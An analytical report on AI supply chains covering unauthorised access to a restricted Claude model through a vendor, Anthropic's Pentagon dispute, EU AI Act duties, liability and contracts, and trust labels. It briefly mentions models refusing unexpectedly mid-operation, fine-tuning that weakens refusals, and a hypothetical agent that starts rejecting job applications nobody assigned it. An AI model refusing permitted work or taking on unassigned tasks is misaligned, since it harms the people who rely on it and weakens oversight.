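Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from general release because the model could attack computer systems, according to The Next Web. Selected organisations could use it for defensive security work under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

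Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group had used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member was reportedly an Anthropic contractor (Fortune, 2026).

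Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, says the company later stated that it had revoked the unauthorised access and had no other concerns about access controls. Revoking the access implies that somebody had it, so the report of unauthorised access appears to be true. The claim that the group did nothing harmful is weaker because it depends on one unnamed person.

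The vendor was working for Anthropic, but the same thing could happen at a consultancy delivering a client's system. Anthropic could choose which companies handled Mythos Preview, but each company's staff and security determined who could use it. A large consultancy might have thousands of people on projects that use a restricted model, including subcontractors the developer has never heard of. Approving named individuals would be slower than approving the firm, but probably worth the delay for a model that can break into networks.

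Being able to stop misuse is also different from noticing it. Anthropic was able to end the group's access, but the group had reportedly been using the model for two weeks by the time the story appeared, and Anthropic has not made clear whether it had noticed anything before journalists asked.

### Claude at the Pentagon

In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic had much less technical control, and its contractual limits on use led to a national dispute.

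The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, uses a data and targeting platform named Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, a programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner and later built Claude into Maven.

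Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions that Anthropic made for national security customers and supplied through partners' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's requests after delivery, and it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. One safeguard gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new version, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies would test before approving.

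The only remaining control was the usage policy. The version for the Pentagon's partners was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called these limits "purely contractual" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

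In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans.

A question about one operation worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, reports that the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor had raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had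 been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so asking the integrator was one of the few ways to find out. If clients treat such questions as a threat, developers will ask fewer and integrators will be slower to answer. A contract could prevent this by specifying who may ask about use, what they may learn, and what happens if they object.

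### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March he made the designation under two laws.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she thought it did not cover openly insisting on a contract term. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

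The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the second law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. By two votes to one, it upheld the decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run for it. The 2018 act is broader because it covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that a good motive makes no difference. Bot Mutiny reports that the court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law.

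Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, a consultancy can use Claude in a system for a bank but not for the Pentagon.

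### Is a developer's control a safeguard or a risk?

The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration on 17 March that this was reasonably likely. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By August, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a deployed model.

The appeals court majority in Washington still thought that Anthropic had too much influence, because its training shapes each new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental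 black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The point about new versions is correct. A client that needs current models has to accept the developer's decisions about what those models will refuse, and testing may not reveal every refusal before it matters. This is true of any developer that trains its own models, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It is a good argument for testing each version and having an alternative ready, but a weaker one for excluding Anthropic in particular. A company planning sabotage would also have had little reason to argue about the contract in public.

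The Pentagon also had a simpler reason to choose another supplier. It wanted to decide for itself which lawful uses to allow. Anthropic accepted its right to switch and offered to help with the move. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to either limit. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. But if Michael's account is right, even that role would worry a commander who might need an answer in minutes.

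The case for giving the developer some control is clearer with an ordinary client. Suppose an official secretly used the benefits assistant to pick out claimants of one nationality for extra checks. The integrator might not object for fear of losing the contract, and the claimants would not know. A developer that noticed the pattern and could threaten to withdraw the model might be the only party able and willing to stop it.

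The same power could hurt claimants if the developer made a mistake. A surge of requests about fraud might look like an attack when it was the agency's annual review, and a sudden suspension could delay thousands of payments. A sensible contract would let the developer block individual dangerous requests at once but require notice, reasons and a quick appeal before it suspended the whole system, except in an emergency. It would also forbid secret changes to the model's behaviour. Clients could then plan for what the developer might do, and the developer could still act against dangerous use.

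### When a client loses its model

The order of 27 February shows how suddenly an organisation can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day. Three days later, the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". By the end of the following week, the Treasury no longer had Anthropic's models. These agencies lost access because the government had barred the supplier, but a client would be in much the same position if a developer suspended its account.

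Integrators had to rebuild systems they had already sold. Palantir held Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, and one source told Reuters that the company would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). Trade associations told the California court that some of their members had also used Claude to produce work now built into their products. Replacing the model would not remove that work, and the members did not know whether the rules covered it.

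Another of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched more easily to a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The ban also created openings for smaller firms. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, describes defence start-ups suddenly taking calls from generals and investors.

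Security approval slowed the Pentagon's move away from Claude. Staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed strict reviews before it could run on a classified network. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". The Pentagon had given itself 180 days from early March, but on 11 September it still expected to need until October to move its classified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

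Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He had an obvious reason to describe the change as smooth, since clients would worry about a platform that depended on one supplier. If he is right, the Pentagon had about seven months to make the change, a large budget and an integrator with a strong incentive to keep the contract, all of which a benefits agency might lack.

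### What a second model costs

An integrator can prepare for such a loss by keeping a second developer's model ready. This requires another contract and security approval, standing instructions adapted to that model, and staff who know how it behaves. The integrator also has to run the client's tests on both models whenever the system changes. An integrator with many clients can use the same software to switch models for all of them, but it has to repeat most of the testing for each client.

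A made-up example gives a sense of when this is worth the money. Suppose losing its model would force the benefits agency to process claims by hand for four months, at an extra cost of £100,000 a month. With a tested second model, the disruption would last only half a month, so the agency would save 3.5 × £100,000, or £350,000. If keeping the second model ready costs £42,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a sudden loss is more than

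£42,000 ÷ £350,000 = 12%.

For most agencies the real chance is probably lower than that. But the same preparation makes planned retirements cheaper, and those happen much more often than bans. The integrator pays for the preparation while the client gets most of the benefit, so the integrator is unlikely to offer it unless the contract covers the cost. A consultancy tied to one developer, as Ode is to Anthropic, has even less reason to suggest it.

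The spare also has to be independent of whatever might fail. A second Claude model would not have helped against a ban on Anthropic, and a rival's model on the same cloud would not help if the problem were the cloud account. It may be cheaper for the benefits agency to test a second model only a few times a year and keep the old search page running, with enough trained caseworkers to answer questions without AI for a few weeks.

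## Who is responsible in law and by contract when a delivered system causes harm?

A spare model or trained caseworkers can keep a service running after a failure, but they do not compensate people the system has already harmed. Those people can usually claim against somebody, most often the organisation that used the system. That organisation's contracts largely determine whether it can recover its loss from the integrator or the developer, and they often leave it to pay most of the cost.

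### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, amended in July 2026, assigns duties by role. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

Because the definition of a provider includes a firm that has a system developed, a company that hires a consultancy can itself be the provider. If Accenture sold a hiring tool under its own brand, Accenture would be the provider and its clients would be deployers. If a retailer paid Accenture to build the same tool and ran it under the retailer's name, the retailer would probably be both provider and deployer, even if its staff wrote none of the code. Before the work starts, the two firms should agree on whose name the system will carry.

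Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, which include those intended for recruitment or for deciding who gets public benefits. An assistant that assesses benefit claims would fall into this category, but one that only explains the rules probably would not. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists the requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider must check the system against these requirements before release, and for a hiring tool it can do so without an outside assessor. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that it is using the system.

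A firm can also become the provider of a system that somebody else made. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when the firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. In Schnurr's example of a changed purpose, a company licenses a general AI system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The new purpose makes the company the provider, although the underlying technology is the same.

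He also describes a harder case, where a company gives all its employees a general assistant and the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs. Staff still rank the candidates by hand, but some ask the assistant to compare them. If these comparisons were enough to make the company a provider, many ordinary employers would become providers. If they were not, an employer could avoid the duties by giving its recruiters a general chatbot instead of a hiring tool.

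A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr thinks a retailer would probably make a substantial modification if it extended a tool for outside applicants to internal promotions, fed it performance reviews and added video analysis. He is less sure about a retailer that only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings, though that also changes who gets an interview. Because changes planned in the original assessment are not substantial, an integrator that describes its planned changes broadly at the start will have to repeat the assessment less often.

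### What the developer has to tell the integrator

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that intend to build on them enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Developers must provide it without waiting for a request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk.

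An integrator building a hiring tool would also need to know, for example, whether the model scores the same CV differently when the applicant's name changes. A developer could write an accurate general description of the model without having tested that.

Under the 2026 amendments, when one firm turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allow access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specifies that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put this in its standard terms, and an integrator that built a high-risk system anyway, such as a hiring tool, would then be in breach and have no right to the developer's help.

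A separate rule, which has no such exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies it with a model or other component to agree in writing on the information, access and help the supplier will give. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final text names AI models explicitly. It also makes breaches of both rules punishable by fines (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

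It is unclear how the two rules apply together if a developer forbids high-risk uses. Neither rule requires a developer to accept a customer, so the practical course for an integrator is probably to find a developer that will sign the agreement before building starts.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that an integrator that reaches a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the developer. The cloud company has a contract with the integrator but may not know how the developer trained or tested the model. CERRE (2025), the think tank that published both of Schnurr's papers, had warned that the Act "barely contemplates" platforms that host large numbers of models. Microsoft, which runs such a platform, is among the companies that supported the 2026 series. Schnurr's concern that suppliers might face excessive demands serves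 Microsoft's interests, but the missing contract is a real problem for integrators too.

### When changing a model makes the integrator responsible for it

Being the provider of a system is different from being the provider of the model inside it. An integrator that fine-tunes a model could in principle take on the developer's duties for the modified version. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as a measure of this, and considers the modifier a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

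Hardly any integrator will come close. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴. A consultancy that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of a client's documents would use about 6 × 10¹⁹, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

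The threshold spares small firms much paperwork, but it is a poor guide to safety. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can badly weaken a model's refusals, and an integrator could do this to a client's model while staying far below the threshold. The integrator would still be responsible for the finished system if that system were high-risk and the integrator were its provider. For other systems, the Act might not require anyone to test whether the model still refuses requests as it did before.

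Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The Commission's guidelines on this are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

### When the rules apply and who enforces them

The amendments postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Only one of the standards was ready by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers update.

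| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and public benefits, including Article 25 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
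| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for public authorities' older systems |

In December 2026, the Commission can therefore fine a developer for inadequate documentation, but nobody can yet fine an integrator for a hiring tool that fails the high-risk requirements.

A private company's hiring tool that goes into service before December 2027 will stay outside those requirements unless its design later changes significantly. Some firms may therefore be tempted to launch early. The advantage might not last, because developers retire models after a year or two, and replacing the model could well count as a significant change. A client can avoid the uncertainty by requiring the integrator by contract to meet the rules from the start.

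Which authority supervises a system can depend on who owns the integrator. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems developed by the same company or group as the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most of the others. If the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls, became the provider of a hiring tool built on an OpenAI model, the AI Office would probably supervise it. If Capgemini built and branded an identical tool, a national authority would supervise it. In both cases, national authorities would still supervise most clients that only use the tool.

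### Compensation for defective AI products

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, and the Act gives victims no general right to damages. The Commission had proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025. Victims must therefore rely on other laws. The most important new one is the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026.

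Suppose a consultancy sells hospitals an assistant that calculates drug doses, and a wrong answer injures a patient. The patient can sue the consultancy as the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. She has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. She can also sue the developer if a defect in its model, as a component, made the whole product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

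Where several firms are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. The firms cannot use a contract or disclaimer to limit what they owe her. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, where the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient's case is likely to be right. These rules help when the supply chain is long, because a patient would have little chance of proving whether the model or the integrator's search step produced the wrong dose.

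The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. A claimant who lost three months' benefits because an assistant gave the wrong income limit would have to use another law. A rejected job applicant would too, as would a business whose AI system simply failed to do the job it was bought for.

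### American rules on intermediaries

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and duties vary by state. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, whatever they intended. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and a difference in outcomes is not enough to prove that intent. An employer could therefore break the Illinois law by using a hiring assistant that complies with the Texas one.

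California's rules, in force since October 2025, are more directly relevant to consultancies because they treat a firm as the employer's agent if it carries out functions such as screening applicants on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools by an independent auditor. An auditor who was involved in developing or distributing the tool does not count as independent, so a consultancy could not audit its own work.

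Federal courts have also begun to consider whether suppliers are liable. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, after being rejected for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether it had discriminated. She relied on the allegation that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, a task that employers traditionally do. By that reasoning, a consultancy that runs a ranking tool for its clients faces more legal risk than the developer of the general model inside it.

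Federal contractors may have to answer for AI suppliers they do not control. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, proposed a clause that would make contractors responsible for their AI suppliers' compliance, even though those suppliers had not signed the government contract. An executive order of July 2025 also tells agencies to write contracts for language models that require a vendor to pay for removing the model if the vendor breaches the order's neutrality principles. An integrator that accepted such a term would need a matching promise from the developer, and a large developer might refuse.

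American banking regulators stated in joint guidance in 2023 that using an outside supplier does not reduce a bank's duty to operate safely and obey the law. They expect banks to check suppliers before hiring them, monitor them, plan for the end of the contract, and consider important subcontractors. A bank that hired a consultancy would therefore have to ask about the AI developer behind the system.

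### British rules on intermediaries

Britain relies mostly on general laws. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer is liable for discrimination in recruitment, including discrimination by an agent acting with its authority. The agent can be liable too, and so can anyone who knowingly helps. A consultancy that screened applicants for a client could be an agent. It is less clear whether a consultancy that delivered software and had no further role would be one, and it would be hard to argue that a developer that had never heard of the client knowingly helped.

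Like the American regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority holds that a firm remains fully responsible for its regulatory duties when it outsources an important function. Since January 2025, British financial regulators have also had powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. Those powers could help with a cloud company whose failure would affect many banks at once, but a bank would still be responsible for a loan assistant that treats customers unfairly.

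### How contracts move the loss

These laws determine who must pay an injured person or a regulator. Contracts determine how much of that money the paying party can recover from others, mainly through four kinds of term. A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product or service, and a disclaimer removes promises that the law might otherwise imply. An indemnity commits one party to cover the other's loss from specified claims. A liability cap limits how much a party must pay.

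In the standard business terms they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered to defend customers against claims that its service infringed intellectual property rights, but made no comparable promise for claims of discrimination, injury or bad advice. Both disclaimed most warranties, excluded liability for lost profits, and limited most of their remaining liability to the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Large customers can negotiate better terms, which are usually confidential.

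Even the intellectual property indemnity had gaps that matter to integrators. Both companies excluded claims arising from modifying the service or combining it with technology they had not supplied, which is what integrators do. If a complaint concerned text that the model had produced from a client's own documents, the developer could argue that combining the model with those documents had caused the problem.

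Developers have a reasonable argument for low liability caps. A developer that charges a few cents per request can't know whether the answer will be used to plan a dinner or screen a job applicant, and it would have to charge everyone more if it insured every possible use. The integrator knows how the system will be used and charges for its work on that use, so it has less excuse for a low cap.

Consultancies commonly promise reasonable skill and care rather than a particular result, and cap their liability at the fees or some multiple of them, though contracts vary. A partial refund, such as Deloitte's in Australia, does not cover what the client lost by relying on the work.

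The law limits these terms to some extent. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions of liability for negligence generally have to be reasonable. Courts are often reluctant to set aside a cap that a large company accepted with its own lawyers present. An indemnity also depends on the ability of the firm that gives it to pay. A claim against AllHere, the start-up behind the Los Angeles schools chatbot, would have been worth little once the company ran out of money.

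### A hiring assistant that discriminates

Suppose a consultancy sells a European retailer a hiring assistant under the consultancy's own brand, and the retailer starts using it in January 2028. The assistant uses a general model to rank applicants by their CVs. In its standing instructions, the consultancy tells the model to favour unbroken employment, which lowers the scores of many women who took time off to raise children. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, the assistant shortlists 300 men and 180 women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and American agencies have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination.

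The developer's documentation was accurate. The consultancy never compared the results for men and women, and the retailer's recruiters interviewed whoever was on the list.

| Party | What it should have done | Its likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Documented the model and agreed in writing what help to give | Little liability, unless it concealed a known fault |
| Consultancy, as provider | Tested for bias, documented the system and monitored its results | A possible fine, and a claim from the retailer |
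| Retailer, as deployer and employer | Overseen the rankings, informed applicants and watched for unfair results | The main target of the applicants' claims |

The rejected women would most naturally sue the retailer, because it was the employer and turned them down. Under EU equality law, a rule that looks neutral can be discriminatory if it disadvantages one sex without a good justification. Once the applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The retailer would gain little by arguing that it had trusted a well-known consultancy.

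If the retailer had put the assistant into service under its own name, the retailer would probably have been the provider as well, and would then have had the duty to test for bias. Only the consultancy's engineers knew how the ranking worked, so the retailer would have needed a contract requiring the consultancy to do the testing and hand over the results.

Suppose the retailer loses €2 million in compensation, legal costs and a repeat of the recruitment. It paid the consultancy €400,000, and the contract caps liability at that amount. The retailer could win its claim against the consultancy in full and still bear €1.6 million, or 80% of the loss. The consultancy spent €30,000 on the model over the past year. Even if the developer were at fault, the consultancy could probably recover no more than that, or 1.5% of the total.

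The cap also affects whether anyone prevents the harm. A €20,000 bias test that cut the chance of this failure from 5% to 1% would have been well worth doing, because it would have saved an expected €80,000 (4% of €2 million). But the consultancy's expected saving was at most €16,000 (4% of €400,000), which is less than the test would have cost. On these figures, a cap above €500,000 would have made the test worthwhile for the consultancy. Fines and damage to its reputation would strengthen its incentive. The retailer could also have paid for the test, since it stood to save an expected €64,000 (4% of the €1.6 million it had at risk).

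### Do many contributors leave nobody accountable?

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described how hard it can be to hold any one person responsible for a decision when many people contribute to it, which he called the "problem of many hands". In the hiring example, the retailer is liable to the applicants, and the consultancy faces a fine and a contract claim. The example does not support the stronger claim, made by some critics of AI supply chains, that nobody ends up accountable.

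Courts have also held deployers liable despite their attempts to blame the technology. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal considered a claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, without needing to determine who had built the chatbot.

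But the party that pays is often not the one that could most easily have prevented the harm. The law article *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* starts from the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability to divide duties among developers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. In the hiring example, the consultancy controlled the instructions and could have foreseen their effect. The retailer benefited from faster recruitment, and the developer had the most technical capability but did not know what the consultancy had written. The consultancy should therefore bear the largest share of responsibility under these principles, but the contract assigns that share to the retailer.

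The critics have a stronger case when systems from different suppliers interact. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one company's system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another company's system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first company improves its estimates with a routine update that it had planned for in its original assessment. The second system now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Every company may have followed the rules for its own product, and no individual system has undergone a substantial modification.

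An injured patient could still sue the hospital for negligence, or either company if its product was defective. She would have difficulty proving what went wrong, because the records that explain it are spread across three organisations. The hospital could prevent much of this by making one firm responsible for testing the combined system after every update, and by requiring both suppliers to give notice of each version and keep records of it.

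Article 25 of the Act assumes that somebody decides to give a general system a high-risk purpose. Schnurr points out that an agent with access to a company's software might take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned. For example, an agent told to clear a manager's inbox might start rejecting job applications. The manager's employer would probably still answer to the applicants under equality law, but the Act does not settle who, if anyone, would have had the provider's duty to test the agent for bias beforehand.

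The first obstacle for most victims is finding out that they have a claim. A rejected applicant cannot see that the assistant shortlisted 30% of men and 18% of women. The retailer and the consultancy have the data to calculate those rates, but little reason to do so unless a law or a contract requires it.

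## Do a partner's name and badges make people trust a system, and should they?

A rejected job applicant can't see how an assistant ranks candidates, and a benefits agency can't easily find out how an integrator's last ten projects went. Both have to rely on indirect signs of quality, such as a familiar name, a partner badge or a certificate. These signs sometimes raise people's trust, but the ones integrators advertise most are weak evidence of whether their systems are safe.

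### Whom people trust with AI

The largest recent survey is by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with 60% for commercial organisations such as banks, 58% for the government, and about four-fifths for universities and healthcare organisations (KPMG, 2025). The survey had no category for consultancies.

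Americans seem warier of companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly.

The Melbourne researchers also asked which of eight measures would make people more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83% agreed that a given measure would. The right to keep one's data out of the system ranked highest, at 86%, and assurance by an independent third party ranked lowest, at 74%. KPMG sells assurance and belongs to Anthropic's partner network, so the low ranking doesn't help its business. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the university team led the design, data collection and analysis.

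These answers are weak evidence of what people would do. Hardly anyone would say that monitoring a system's accuracy made them trust it less, so the question is leading.

### What happens when researchers add a label

Experiments are better evidence, but their results conflict. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100, before and after learning that the systems had earned a label. Before, average trust was 67 for low-stakes uses such as route planning and 49 for high-stakes uses such as hiring. Trust rose for both after people learned of the label, especially for high-stakes uses. But the same people gave the before and after ratings, and there was no comparison group, so some may have raised their scores because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

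*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that compared people who saw a label with people who did not. Labels increased trust and the intention to use a system, and labels that listed the principles behind them worked better than plain ones. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled systems less, so a good integrator without a badge might lose trust because its competitors have one.

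Other researchers found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which seals generally did not affect trust, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Each person had either an automated adviser with no assurance, one certified by a reliable agency, one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences, or, for comparison, a certified human adviser.

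The assurance had almost no effect on trust. The median investment was €65,000 with the mathematically proven adviser, compared with €50,000, but the researchers treat this difference only as a tendency. Learning that an investment had succeeded or failed changed trust much more. If clients behave the same way, an integrator's success stories will probably persuade them more than its certificates.

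The closest thing to a test of whether a famous name builds trust comes from medicine. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 American adults. Each person saw six pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash, and chose one visit from each pair. The table shows how much each feature of a visit changed the chance that people chose it.

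| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| A clinician present | +18.4 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group | +11.1 |
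| Certification by the local hospital | +7.8 |

The Mayo Clinic's name had as much effect as the regulator's approval. Performance mattered more than any one certificate, but the effects of the three certificates sum to 30 points. If the effects do add up, which the study did not test, a system with all three certificates that performs worse than a general practitioner would rank above an uncertified one that performs as well as a specialist. Real patients and clients rarely know how well a system performs, so certificates may influence them even more.

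*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for a heart-monitoring device on 340 American patients. Information about regulatory approval, high performance, a clinician's oversight or the benefit over usual care raised the likelihood of trust by 14% to 19%. Details of how the maker managed safety risks had less influence, understandably, since "proactive auditing" means little to most patients. This gives companies a reason to advertise approvals more than safety work.

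No published study appears to test how a consultancy's name affects trust. The Mayo Clinic result suggests that a respected name can help, but the clinic appeared as a certifier in its own field, while a consultancy usually builds the system and earns money from it. A researcher could test this by describing the same benefits assistant to randomly chosen groups of officials, attributing it to Accenture for one group and to an unknown firm for another. Officials would be better participants than the public because they hire integrators.

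### What each signal is evidence of

Even if a consultancy's name or badge does raise trust, it may not deserve to. That depends on what somebody checked before awarding it.

| Signal | What somebody has checked | What the client still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's partner tier | The firm's certified staff, live systems and customer references | How often its systems fail |
| A practitioner's certificate | One person's knowledge, by examination | Whether that person will work on the project |
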